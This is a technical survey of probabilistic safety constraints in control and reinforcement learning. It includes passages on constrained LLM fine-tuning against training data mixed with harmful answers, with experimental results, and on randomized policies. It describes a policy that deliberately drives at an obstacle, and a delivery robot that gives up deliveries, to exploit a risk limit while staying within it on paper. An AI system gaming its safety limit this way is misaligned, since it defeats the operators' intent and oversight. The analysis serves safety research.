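Both methods used only a small part of the 5% allowance. Nemirovski and Shapiro tuned them by loosening each one and checking the result against 10,000 simulated outcomes. For the exponential bound, they could raise the nominal allowance from 5% to 30% before the measured risk came close to 5%. Tuning recovers much of the lost profit, but it needs plenty of fresh data and an allowed risk large enough to measure.

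### The surrogate for fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab use a ramp with a fixed slope β. Their constraint is

(1/n) Σ max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0) ≤ α.

In the main experiments τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. Since βτ = 1, the expression inside the maximum is 10Δ_i, so the constraint caps the average rise in loss at 0.005, with falls counted as zero. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a exceeds τ with probability at most a/τ, which here is 0.005/0.1, or 5%. The surrogate therefore implies the chance constraint, but it does so by limiting an average. Unlike the average that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise, this one doesn't let improvements on some examples offset rises in loss on others.

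Fixing β is the same as fixing the scale t at 1/β in the CVaR construction. In the example with 5,000 prompts this makes no difference, and five safe responses can again fall to 0.01. But if fine-tuning also lowers the loss by 0.1 on all the other prompts, the CVaR constraint lets 11 responses fall to 0.01, while the surrogate still allows five. The surrogate uses its whole 5% allowance only when each failing example is barely over the threshold and no other example gets worse.

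The surrogate is convex in the policy. Each Δ_i is a constant minus the logarithm of π(y_i|x_i), so it is convex, and taking the maximum with zero and averaging both preserve convexity. With these settings, the reference policy also satisfies the surrogate constraint because it has Δ_i = 0 everywhere. The policies that satisfy the constraint therefore form a non-empty convex inner approximation of the safe set.

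### From policies to network weights

Training changes a network's policy only indirectly, through its weights. If a designer could set the response distribution for each prompt freely, and no safety prompt appeared in the fine-tuning data, the model could learn the new task and keep its old behaviour on every safety prompt. These two goals conflict because all prompts share the same weights. As in the earlier example with adjustable scores, convexity in the policy also does not carry over to the weights.

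Entesari and Fazlyab train LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. This product alone is enough to make the set of allowed weights nonconvex. Suppose a toy adapter has two weights, u and v, and the model gives the safe response a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = log 4 + uv. The reference model has uv = 0 and a probability of 0.8. The weights (2, 0) and (0, −2) also give uv = 0, so both leave the model unchanged. Their average, (1, −1), gives uv = −1, which lowers the probability to 0.595 and raises the loss by 0.30, three times the threshold.

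The training method does not rely on convexity in the weights. Let g(θ) be the left-hand side of the surrogate minus α, so that weights θ are acceptable when g(θ) ≤ 0, and let L be the fine-tuning loss. Ordinary training moves in the direction −∇L. At each step, Entesari and Fazlyab use the closest direction v that satisfies

∇g · v ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. For fixed θ this is a half-space of directions, so the projection onto it is unique and has a formula. If −∇L already satisfies the inequality, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise it uses v = −∇L − λ∇g, with

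λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L)/‖∇g‖².

If the weights moved continuously in this direction and all gradients were exact, g would change at a rate of at most −κg, so g(t) ≤ g(0)e^(−κt). Training that began with g ≤ 0 would then never violate the surrogate. With the settings above, training begins at g = −0.05.

This keeps the model safe during training but doesn't guarantee a good result. Training can reach only weights connected to the starting point by a continuous safe path, and it can stop at a local optimum, as in the brake example. It may therefore miss a better safe model.

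Real training also takes finite steps. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so a single step can, to first order, use up all the remaining slack in the constraint, and curvature in g can then carry the weights over the limit. They list AdamW as the optimiser for every method. AdamW rescales each component of a gradient separately, so if it also processes the corrected direction, the actual step may not satisfy the inequality.

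Each step also estimates g from only ten safety examples. If 5% of all examples fail, about 60% of such batches contain no failing example. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the guarantee requires exact values and suggest adding a buffer to g to allow for sampling error.

### What the fine-tuning experiments found

The researchers tested the method on three open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe prompt-response pairs from the BeaverTails dataset and used the resulting aligned model as the reference. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, of which half were harmful answers and half came from an ordinary task, either judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To measure harm, they ran the models on 700 new harmful prompts and counted the responses that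 an automatic classifier flagged. They compared the method with plain fine-tuning and seven defences.

On the two classification tasks, the method kept harm near the reference level with little loss of accuracy. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and SST-2, plain fine-tuning raised the share of flagged responses from 35.0% to 54.6%, while the method left it at 34.0%. Accuracy was 97.3% with plain fine-tuning and 95.7% with the method. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied the share of harmful training examples from 5% to 50%, the flagged share stayed between 31.1% and 34.0%.

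The mathematics task is a harder test because the aligned models were poor at it. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts with a flagged response, followed by the percentage of mathematics problems solved. SafeLoRA and AsFT are the defences that kept harm lowest on this task. SafeLoRA projects the finished adapter onto directions associated with safety, and AsFT penalises updates that depart from such a direction during training.

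| Model | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 / 28.0 | 43.4 / 38.0 | 55.3 / 18.5 |
| Aligned (reference) | 35.0 / 17.0 | 54.6 / 25.0 | 78.6 / 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7 / 63.3 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 89.4 / 35.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 / 13.5 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 77.8 / 17.3 |
| AsFT | 34.8 / 13.8 | 52.9 / 23.5 | 79.6 / 20.5 |
| Chance-constrained | 36.0 / 26.7 | 54.8 / 32.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

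Entesari and Fazlyab argue that the fair comparison is between methods that keep harm near the reference level, and among these, theirs solved the most problems with every model. The margin for the 4B model is uncertain. Its accuracy of 26.7% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 11 points, and a separate run in the paper reached 14.0%, below the reference. The advantage was steadier when at most a quarter of the training data was harmful. Their method's accuracy was then 38% to 40%, against 13% to 15% for SafeLoRA and AsFT, but its flagged share was two to four points higher.

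A constraint relative to a reference does not correct harm already present in the reference. For two of the three models, the alignment stage increased harm. The aligned Llama model gave a flagged response to 78.6% of the harmful prompts, and the method kept the rate at that level. The original 9B model was less harmful and better at mathematics than the version the method produced.

The results also provide little information about the tail that the constraint is supposed to control. Entesari and Fazlyab report that the 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score for the 9B model rose from 0.781 in the reference to between 0.822 and 0.857, depending on the task. SafeLoRA and AsFT did better on all three tasks. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.20 had almost no effect on the flagged share, which stayed between 30.0% and 32.0%. If α worked as a reliability setting, this twentyfold increase should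 have changed the flagged share noticeably.

They also tried other values of τ and β, but in four of those settings the reference model violates the surrogate constraint before training begins. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, for instance, the ramp equals 0.9 for an example whose loss has not changed, but its average can be at most 0.05. The method then has to lower the safety loss, not just keep it the same. Similar harm scores across all these settings therefore do not show that the constraint is easy to tune.

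A deeper weakness is that the loss on one written response is a poor measure of safety. A long response has a tiny probability even under a good model, say 10⁻²⁰. A policy could keep 95% of that probability, assign almost all the remaining probability to a harmful answer, and still pass with τ = 0.1. Networks rarely change this way, but the experiments include a milder case. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a 4B model aligned by another method, Antibody, the flagged share rose from 20.4% to between 34.7% and 37.8% despite the constraint. They conclude that the log-loss did not fully capture the extra safety, and add that they had not retuned τ for the new reference. For future work, they suggest scoring the model's own responses with a reward model.

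### Limiting the average cost instead

Other work on language models avoids unions of convex sets by limiting an expected cost. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start from the requirement that every possible response have low cost. They say this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so, like many others, they limit the average cost instead.

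In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) limit a language model's average cost without retraining it. They maximise the average reward r(x, y), minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model, while keeping the average cost c(x, y) at or below a budget b. The average cost is affine in the policy, so the safe set is convex. The objective is concave, so if some policy has an average cost below b, Slater's condition holds and the duality gap is zero.

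For a given price λ on cost, the best policy is

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β),

which has the same exponential form as the KL projection of an unsafe policy. A computer can find the right price by the same halving method, so a search for one number replaces a search over all policies.

Suppose a single prompt has two possible responses, a helpful but risky one with reward 1 and cost 1, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0. The reference policy chooses each half the time, β = 1, and the budget is b = 0.5. With no penalty on cost, the best policy gives the risky response 73% of the time. At λ = 1, the two responses have the same net reward, so the best policy gives the risky response 50% of the time and exactly meets the budget. Its objective is 0.5, which equals the bound from penalizing the cost.

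The convenience comes from ignoring how the cost is spread over prompts. In the earlier two-prompt example, suppose the cost is 1 when the model does not give the safe response and 0 when it does. The policies (0.8, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.8) both have an average cost of 0.595, and so does their blend. All three meet a budget of 0.6, even though each of the first two gives the safe response to one of the prompts only 1% of the time.

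Chittepu and colleagues estimate λ from a small set of prompts and then use the net reward r − λc to choose among several complete responses. They tested this on two models with 3 billion parameters. Smaller values of λ broke the cost limit, and larger ones gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. Separate reward and cost models showed a clear trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, and Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was mostly rating overall quality.

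The paper claims an exact link to the expected-cost limit only for methods that sample complete responses. Methods that steer the model token by token would need to average over all possible continuations to follow the formula. This is intractable, so for them the calibrated λ is a heuristic. Even choosing the best of several complete responses only approximates the exponential policy.

The zero duality gap also applies to policies, not to weights. Du and colleagues cite Zhang and co-authors' analysis of the gap that appears when a network can represent only some policies. Entesari and Fazlyab tested a version of their method that adjusts a penalty during training instead of correcting each step. This version avoids the correction's extra computation, which roughly doubles training time, but it left more harm on AG News (34.6% of responses flagged, against 32.4% with the correction) and GSM8K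 (38.0% against 30.3%), and slightly less on SST-2. They attribute the difference to timing, since the correction protects the model throughout training and the penalty adjusts only after a violation.

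## A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on either side

Many controllers choose a single action in each state, such as a steering angle, so the shape of the set of safe actions matters as well as the shape of the set of safe distributions. Suppose an obstacle covers the stretch from −1 to 1 on a line across a vehicle's path. The vehicle aims at a point a on the line and crosses it at a + ξ, where ξ is a normal disturbance with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It collides if it crosses between −1 and 1, so the collision probability is

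C(a) = Φ(2 − 2a) − Φ(−2 − 2a).

Aiming at 2 or at −2 gives a collision probability of about 0.023. Aiming at their average, 0, gives about 0.95. With δ = 0.05, an aim is safe if it is at least 1.82 or at most −1.82, so the safe actions form two separate pieces.

A stricter limit does not join the pieces. At δ = 0.001 they begin at 2.55 and −2.55, so the set is not eventually convex. Prékopa's theorem does not apply, even though the normal disturbance is log-concave, because the theorem concerns the probability of landing inside a convex region and the vehicle has to land outside one. If the stretch from −1 to 1 were a lane the vehicle had to stay in with 95% probability, the safe aims would form one interval, from about −0.1 to 0.1.

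### Averaging distributions instead of aims

Now let the vehicle draw its aim from a distribution μ before it sets off. Its collision probability is

∫ C(a) dμ(a).

This is the same linear cap on the chance of harm, with an integral in place of a sum, so the set of safe distributions is convex even though the set of safe aims is not. Choosing between aims of 2 and −2 with equal probability gives a collision probability of 0.023, the same as either aim alone.

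In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue that an optimal policy never needs more than a coin flip between two actions in each state. They call this a flipping-based policy, and both the actions and their probabilities can depend on the state. (This is a different group from the Shen and Jiang who studied Wasserstein distance.)

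Their safety requirement is that whenever the current state is safe, the next T states are all safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They define the risk and value of an action a as those of taking a now and following a fixed optimal policy afterwards. A distribution over actions has the average risk and average value of the actions it mixes, and the task is to find the distribution with the highest average value whose average risk is at most δ.

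The proof is easiest to follow on a plot where each action is a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. Distributions over actions reach exactly the points in the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the plotted actions. The best permitted point lies on the edge of the hull, because from an interior point one could move straight up and gain value at no extra risk. Some straight line passes through that point with the whole hull on one side. This line meets the hull either at a single action or along a segment between two actions, so mixing at most two actions reaches the best point.

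The theorem assumes that the action set is closed and bounded, that the reward is continuous, and that the next state depends continuously on the current state, the action and a random disturbance. It also assumes zero probability that the least safe state in the next T steps lies exactly on the safety boundary. These conditions make the risk vary continuously with the action and ensure that a best distribution exists. When δ = 0, the policy doesn't need the coin, because both actions must be free of risk and it can always take the more valuable one.

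For T above 1, the proof has a gap. It changes the action distribution in one state and assumes that the limits in all other states still hold. Suppose a robot crosses corridor A and then corridor B, with T = 2 and δ = 0.05. Driving fast does harm 5% of the time in either corridor and earns a reward of 1 in A and 0.5 in B, while driving slowly is harmless and earns nothing. The best safe policy is to drive fast in A and slowly in B if the robot starts in A, but to drive fast in B if it starts there. Driving fast in both corridors gives a robot that starts in A a 9.75% chance of doing harm, which exceeds δ. So no single safe policy is best from every state, although the theorem assumes one exists. The argument for two actions also no longer applies directly, because several limits can restrict the same distribution. With T = 1, as in the obstacle example, each limit involves only one state's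 distribution and the argument holds.

### Tests of the coin in simulation

Shen and colleagues first simulated a point that drives from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, past two round danger zones with a gap between them. The reward is higher the sooner the point gets close to its goal. With a limit of 17% on the chance of entering a zone, their best deterministic policy drove around the zones and earned an average reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy earned 1.83 with the same measured risk. It sometimes drove through the gap and otherwise took a more cautious detour than the deterministic policy. Once the limit reached about 22%, the deterministic policy could drive through the gap every time, so randomizing no longer helped.

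To find a flipping-based policy in practice, Shen and colleagues train several ordinary policies under different limits. A linear program then chooses two of them and a fixed probability for the coin. The program averages the rewards and risks of complete runs, which is correct if the vehicle tosses the coin once, at the start, but their published algorithm tosses it at every step.

Suppose the vehicle approaches the obstacle in ten steps and moves 0.2 to the left or right in each. If it tosses a fair coin once to choose a side for all ten steps, it ends up aiming at 2 or −2 and collides 2.3% of the time. Tossing a new coin at every step raises the collision rate to about 78%, because most of the moves cancel. Making the probability of each move depend on the vehicle's position avoids this, since a vehicle that has started to the right can keep going right. The theorem allows for this, but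 the algorithm uses a fixed probability, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The larger tests used Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Shen and colleagues added the coin to four existing training methods and tested them with two robots. They describe training two of the methods at ten cost limits between 40 and 180. The coin raised the average reward at the same average cost wherever the curve of reward against cost limit was convex (bending upwards), and made no difference elsewhere. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence consists of charts based on three or five random seeds per method, and the coin widened the error bars.

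These tests also limited the average cost instead of the probability of harm. If every unsafe step costs 1, keeping the average cost below δ keeps the chance of harm below δ, but a limit of 40 guarantees nothing about that chance. Shen and colleagues did measure how often the robots collided within 3, 10 or 30 steps, and collisions became more frequent as the average cost rose. They warn that these results are unstable because they come from only 25 runs.

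### Driving at the obstacle on purpose

A vehicle that drives straight at the obstacle 3% of the time and aims at 2.5 otherwise meets the 5% limit. The collision probability is 0.954 when it drives straight at the obstacle and 0.00135 when it aims at 2.5, so the total is 0.03 × 0.954 + 0.97 × 0.00135, or about 3.0%. Yet in 3% of runs the vehicle chooses an action that is predictably very likely to end in a collision.

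Whether an optimiser would choose such a policy depends on the reward. If the vehicle loses time in proportion to the width of its detour, the best safe policy always aims at 1.82 (or always at −1.82), and randomising does not help. If every detour instead adds ten seconds, however wide it is, and the alternative to driving straight is an aim of 2.5, the best policy drives straight as often as the limit allows, which is 5.1% of the time. This saves half a second per run on average, and almost all of the collisions come from runs in which the vehicle makes no detour. The delivery robot that "gave up" on some deliveries exploited its limit in the same way.

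Defenders of the coin can reply that the policy stays within the operator's limit on the frequency of collisions. A vehicle that always aims at 1.94 also collides in 3.0% of runs, and a bystander who doesn't know how the coin will land faces the same risk from both vehicles. Anyone who still prefers the vehicle that always aims at 1.94 must care about something besides the probability of a collision, and should include that concern in the requirement.

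The reply is correct about frequencies, but it leaves out that people can act on the result of the toss. The coin lands before the vehicle sets off, when someone could still stop it, while the disturbance arrives too late for that. A monitor that rechecked the 5% limit after the toss would block the 3% of runs that head for the obstacle, and it would never need to block the vehicle that aims at 1.94. If there is time to intervene between the toss and the action, the two vehicles are not equally safe in practice.

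An operator can avoid the problem by requiring safety after the toss, so that every aim the vehicle might draw has a collision probability of at most 0.05. The vehicle may then draw only from the two pieces, at or beyond 1.82 on either side. The distributions on these pieces still form a convex set, because a mixture of two of them puts no probability on the gap. This convexity is of little use, because the expected reward is an average of the rewards of safe aims, so the best single aim does at least as well as any random choice among them. Finding the best aim requires searching both pieces, which is the original non-convex problem.

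A compromise is to limit the collision probability to 5% on average and to 10% for each aim. The 10% limit excludes every aim between −1.64 and 1.64, so the vehicle can never drive straight at the obstacle. The 5% limit still lets it balance an aim with a risk between 5% and 10% against a safer one. The allowed aims again form two separate pieces, one on each side of the obstacle, and the designer must search both.

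### Jumps in the nearest safe action

Many controllers use a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. With the obstacle ahead, the filter changes an aim of 0.01 to 1.82 and an aim of −0.01 to −1.82, so a change of 0.02 in the input changes the output by 3.64. At exactly 0, two safe aims are equally near, and the filter needs an extra rule to choose between them. If noise keeps changing the sign of the controller's output, the filtered vehicle can swerve left and right and drive toward the obstacle, much like the vehicle whose side is chosen by a coin toss at every step.

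Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) avoid such jumps in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* by assuming that the safe actions in each state form a convex set. They call the assumption mild because designers commonly build convex inner approximations. For the vehicle, however, any convex set of safe aims lies on one side of the obstacle. If a parked car later blocks that side, a filter built on this approximation has no safe aim left, even though the other side is free.

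Even with a convex set, a learner faces a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the filter accepts only aims of 1.82 or more. It changes −1, 0 and 1.5 to 1.82, so all three lead to the same outcome and reward, and the learner gets no sign that 1.5 was closer to being safe.

The effect depends on where the designer puts the filter. If the designer treats it as part of the environment, an accurate estimate of each action's value is flat across all the unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same safe action, so it gives no direction for improvement. If the designer instead treats the filter as part of the policy and differentiates through it during training, the derivative is zero in the direction of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two on four simulated tasks. For deterministic policies, putting the filter inside the policy gave clearly worse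 results on three of them, partly because some training runs did not converge. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the value estimate can help because they keep it from being completely flat.

The usual remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposed action and the filtered one. With a suitable penalty, the policy with a built-in filter matched or beat the other arrangement on all four tasks, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. On a set with two pieces, such a penalty would push an aim of 0.1 to the right and an aim of −0.1 to the left, regardless of which side has the higher reward, so the learner's starting point can determine which side it passes on.

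### Safe exploration across a gap

A learner that must never take an unsafe action has to start from one known to be safe and expand the range of actions it takes as it gathers evidence. Proofs that this works have relied on star-convexity. A set is star-convex around a point if the straight line from that point to every member stays inside the set. This is a weaker condition than convexity; a five-pointed star is star-convex around its centre but not convex. However, a set made of two separate pieces is not star-convex around any point.

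Star-convexity helps because the best action may not yet look safe to the learner. A point partway along the line from the known safe action to the best one will look safe, and star-convexity guarantees that this point corresponds to an available action. As the evidence improves, the learner can move closer to the best action.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without this property. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers, called features, describes each combination of state and action, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Every action the learner takes must have a cost of at most τ, so choosing at random between actions does not make an unsafe one permissible.

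In one example, a car is merging into traffic. It can slow down and let the other cars pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of them, but anything in between leads to a collision. A separate module removes the actions that would cause a collision, which leaves two disconnected groups. The car then has to learn which of the remaining actions keep it in its lane.

Because of the gap, a small change in the learner's estimates can rule out every action on one side. Suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, larger actions are better, and an action a is acceptable if γa ≤ 0.5. When the estimate of γ rises from 0.74 to 0.76, the best acceptable action falls from 0.676 to 0.333. Without the gap, it would fall only to 0.658.

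Such jumps undermine the standard proof that learning succeeds. The proof approximates every value function the learner might compute with one from a finite list, and its guarantee weakens as the list grows. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that, in a version of this example with many states and a jump at a different γ in each, the list needs at least as many functions as there are states. With a continuum of states, no finite list is enough. They also found that an earlier proof for the star-convex case, by Amani and co-authors, overlooked the fact that the allowed actions depend on the data. Their corrected proof has an extra factor of √log(1/τ) in the bound.

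For sets with gaps, they replace star-convexity with a "local point assumption". Within the plane that contains the features of a linear MDP, every feature vector within a small distance ε of the known safe action's features must correspond to an available action. The learner must also be able to start from any available action whose cost is between τ − ι and τ, and move towards the safe action until the cost has fallen to τ − ι. The set may have gaps elsewhere. The assumption is not strictly weaker than star-convexity, because star-convexity does not require a full neighbourhood around the safe action.

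The algorithm spends its first episodes on random actions at distance ε from the known safe one. These are all safe because costs cannot rise past the limit over such a short distance. They make the estimates precise enough that the set of apparently safe actions no longer changes abruptly. The algorithm then chooses the most promising action in that set. With high probability it never breaks the cost limit, and the total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. In the merging simulation, 2,000 initial episodes were enough to show this slow growth, and the car never left its lane.

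The drawback is the length of the first phase, which grows in proportion to 1/(ε²ι²) when the margins are small. Halving both ε and ι makes it about 16 times as long. The designer must also know in advance that the gaps are not close to the limit, which is hard to check when the learner is still trying to find out the costs.

### Policies that have to be normal

Controllers with continuous actions often draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from a network. This restriction can make a convex problem non-convex. Suppose two policies draw their aim from normal distributions with standard deviation 0.2, one with mean 2.2 and the other with mean −2.2. Each collides 1.3% of the time. Choosing between them by coin toss gives the same collision rate, but the resulting distribution has two peaks, so it is not normal.

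A designer limited to normal policies has no good substitute for the coin toss. Averaging the two means gives a policy that aims near the centre and collides 94% of the time. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the coin toss is spread over the obstacle and both sides of it, and collides 34% of the time. The distributions that satisfy the linear cap still form a convex set, but the normal distributions among them do not.

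Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, accept this restriction for the sake of speed. They measure a base policy's failure rate and allow a new policy to make any action at most R times as likely as the base policy does. Over a run of T steps, the new policy's failure rate is at most R^T times the base rate. The limit on action probabilities is linear in the new policy, so the permitted distributions form a convex set, which always contains the base policy.

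They then consider only normal policies with independent components. The permitted means and standard deviations also form a convex set, so a computer can project an unsafe policy onto it in milliseconds. This set is convex in the parameters but not in the policies themselves. The new policy must also have a smaller standard deviation than the base policy in every component, because if it were wider, its density would exceed any fixed multiple of the base policy's far from the mean.

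In their simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering a round hazard. The base policy drove clockwise around the hazard and failed at most 0.9% of the time, and runs lasted up to 21 steps. With R = 1.12, the guarantee allowed a failure rate of 10%, while the average successful run shortened only from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At about R = 1.25, the guarantee allowed any failure rate. The measured risk was much lower than these limits. Even with R = 100, a policy that Cloete and colleagues trained with the projection in place kept its average path outside the hazard and took 12.0 steps, and tests put its failure rate at no more than about 2.5%. When they projected a policy that had learned to ignore the hazard, its average path crossed the hazard at R = 100.

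A designer can enlarge the class instead. Shen and colleagues suggest a network that outputs two normal distributions and the probability of choosing each. This class is not convex either, because the average of two such policies can have four humps. But where their theorem holds, the class contains policies arbitrarily close to an optimal one, which is often sufficient.

### When the state can replace the coin

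A vehicle that meets obstacles in many different situations can drive straight in some and steer around the obstacle in others, without randomizing its actions. Lyapunov's convexity theorem, from 1940, gives a condition under which this works as well as choosing by coin flip. It applies to a measure that assigns a list of finitely many numbers to each set of states. The measure must be non-atomic, which means that any set with non-zero measure has a subset whose measure is neither zero nor equal to that of the whole set. The lists that the measure assigns then form a closed, convex set.

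To apply Lyapunov's theorem, take two deterministic policies, f and g. For any set B of states, the vehicle can follow f in B and g everywhere else. Let ν(B) be the resulting change in average risk and reward, compared with following g everywhere. Then ν(B) is (0, 0) when B is empty and the full difference between f and g when B contains every state. By the theorem, for every weight w between 0 and 1, some set B gives exactly w times the full difference. Following f in that set and g elsewhere therefore has the same average risk and reward as flipping a coin that chooses f with probability w and g otherwise.

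For instance, the vehicle could read a clock when it arrives at the obstacle and drive straight if less than 0.03 of the current second has passed. If arrival times are spread evenly, it drives straight 3% of the time, the same as with the coin. The same approach closes the duality gap of 1/6 that appeared when the warehouse robot had a single corridor and was not allowed to randomise. With a continuum of such corridors and a limit on the average chance of harm, the robot can drive fast in one sixth of them.

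The theorem shows that the set of achievable averages is convex, but averaging actions can still be unsafe. If f aims at 2 and g at −2 in some state, aiming halfway between them still leads to a collision. The argument also assumes that the choice of policy does not affect which states occur, and that no single state has positive probability. With finitely many states, the match is only approximate. For example, if there are 100 equally likely situations and the alternative is an aim of 2.5, the vehicle can drive straight in five of them under the 5% limit, whereas it could do so 5.1% of the time if it chose by coin toss.

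None of this works if the limit applies in every state. Lyapunov's theorem preserves finitely many averages, but a separate limit in each of a continuum of states imposes infinitely many conditions. A low risk in one state can then no longer offset a high risk in another. In the states where the vehicle drives straight, it collides 95% of the time, however rare those states are. Mixing two actions within a single state requires randomizing, and the objection to driving at the obstacle on purpose applies again. That objection is even stronger against a rule based on the clock, because anyone who knows the rule and the arrival time can tell in advance which runs will almost certainly end in a collision.

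## Harm that can happen at any step of a run

In a run of several steps, a policy's early actions affect which states it reaches later. Suppose a warehouse robot starts in corridor A. With probability x it drives into loading bay B, and otherwise it parks and the run ends safely. In the bay, with probability y it takes a shortcut, which always causes harm, and otherwise it takes a longer route, which never does. The probability of harm in a run is therefore xy.

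Let δ = 0.1. The policies (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both safe, because the first never takes the shortcut and the second never reaches the bay. Mixing them equally in each state gives (0.5, 0.5), which causes harm in 25% of runs. Tossing a coin once at the start of a run to choose which policy to follow throughout never causes harm.

### Averaging visits instead of actions

In the brake example, the robot had to remember the result of its coin toss. Here it doesn't need to, if the designer averages occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state-action pair. For runs of H steps, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define q_t(s,a) as the probability that the policy is in state s at step t and takes action a there. For the robot, these probabilities are x for entering the bay, 1 − x for parking, xy for the shortcut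 and x(1 − y) for the long way.

Averaging the occupancy measures of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 1/2 for entering, 1/2 for parking, 0 for the shortcut and 1/2 for the long way. The policy with these visits is (0.5, 0), which never does harm. State-by-state mixing gave both policies equal weight in the bay, although only the first ever gets there. Averaging occupancy measures weights each policy's behaviour in a state by how often it visits that state. The resulting policy has the same visit probabilities as the coin toss, but needs no memory. (For the fragile brakes, this works only if the state records whether they are hot.)

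If a run starts in state s with probability μ(s), and p(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′, every occupancy measure satisfies the flow equations

Σ_a q_1(s,a) = μ(s),

Σ_a q_t(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s|s′,a′) q_{t−1}(s′,a′) for t = 2, …, H,

together with q_t(s,a) ≥ 0. The second line requires the probability of being in s at step t to equal the total probability of arriving there from step t − 1.

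Conversely, every solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. To recover the policy, divide by the total for the state:

π_t(a|s) = q_t(s,a) / Σ_b q_t(s,b).

If the total is zero, the policy never reaches s at step t, and any action distribution will do. At step 1 this policy visits each state with probability μ(s), so it visits each state-action pair with probability q_1(s,a). If its visit probabilities match q at step t − 1, then by the flow equations it reaches each state at step t with the right probability, and multiplying by π_t(a|s) gives q_t(s,a). By induction, its visit probabilities match q at every step.

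The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, since they are defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities and are bounded because the entries for each step sum to 1. If action a in state s costs c_t(s,a), the expected total cost is Σ c_t(s,a)q_t(s,a), which is linear in q. Each expected-cost constraint restricts q to a half-space, so the allowed set is still a polytope however many such constraints there are. For the robot, the curved constraint xy ≤ 0.1 becomes a linear limit of 0.1 on visits to the shortcut.

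A constrained Markov decision process is the problem of maximising expected reward under limits of this kind. When the model is known, it is a linear program with one variable for each step, state and action. Solving it also shows whether any policy meets all the limits. If there is only one limit, comparing it with the lowest expected cost of any policy is enough to tell.

Efroni and colleagues point out that the usual step-by-step method for finding an optimal policy may fail here, because the best choice for the bay alone may use up too much of the limit for the whole run. The best policy may also have to randomise. With one limit, however, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state at one step. As with the three speeds, a single limit creates new corners only on the edges of the original polytope, and here each edge joins two deterministic policies that differ in only one state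 at one step.

### When a chance of harm is an expected cost

If harm ends the run, it can happen at most once, so its probability equals the expected number of times it happens. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) uses this for robots that must reach a target without entering a forbidden set. The chance that a robot enters the forbidden set before reaching the target is the expected number of visits to each state times the chance of stepping from that state into the set, summed over all states.

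If harm can happen repeatedly, the expected cost counts every occurrence. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) starts from the requirement that a whole run stay in a safe region with probability at least 1 − δ, and replaces it with a limit on the expected number of steps outside. By the union bound, if that number is at most δ, so is the probability of any unsafe step. But this limit can be much stricter than the original requirement. If a robot that leaves the region typically stays outside for ten steps, a limit of 0.1 lets it leave in only about 1% of runs, while the original requirement would allow 10%. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by recording in the state whether harm has already happened, so that only the first occurrence counts. Occupancy measures determine only the average cost, so they can't directly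 express a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget.

### Safety from every state

The policy (0, 1) is safe only because the robot never enters the bay. If a worker restarts the robot there, harm is certain. To rule out such policies, an operator can require that, from every state, the chance of harm in the rest of the run be at most δ. In the example, this means y ≤ 0.1 for the bay and xy ≤ 0.1 for the corridor. The second condition follows from the first, so the safe set is a rectangle, which is convex.

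This convexity is fragile. Suppose driving into the bay itself does harm 5% of the time, which ends the run. The two conditions become

y ≤ 0.1 and x(0.05 + 0.95y) ≤ 0.1.

The policies (1, 1/19) and (20/29, 1/10) meet both conditions, and each has exactly a 10% chance of harm from A. Their midpoint has about a 10.35% chance of harm from A, so it is unsafe.

Occupancy measures still help in this small example. For any policy that sometimes enters the bay, the condition there is that at most a tenth of the visits to the bay end in the shortcut. That condition is linear in q, and so is the condition in A. But this works only because all runs begin in the same place.

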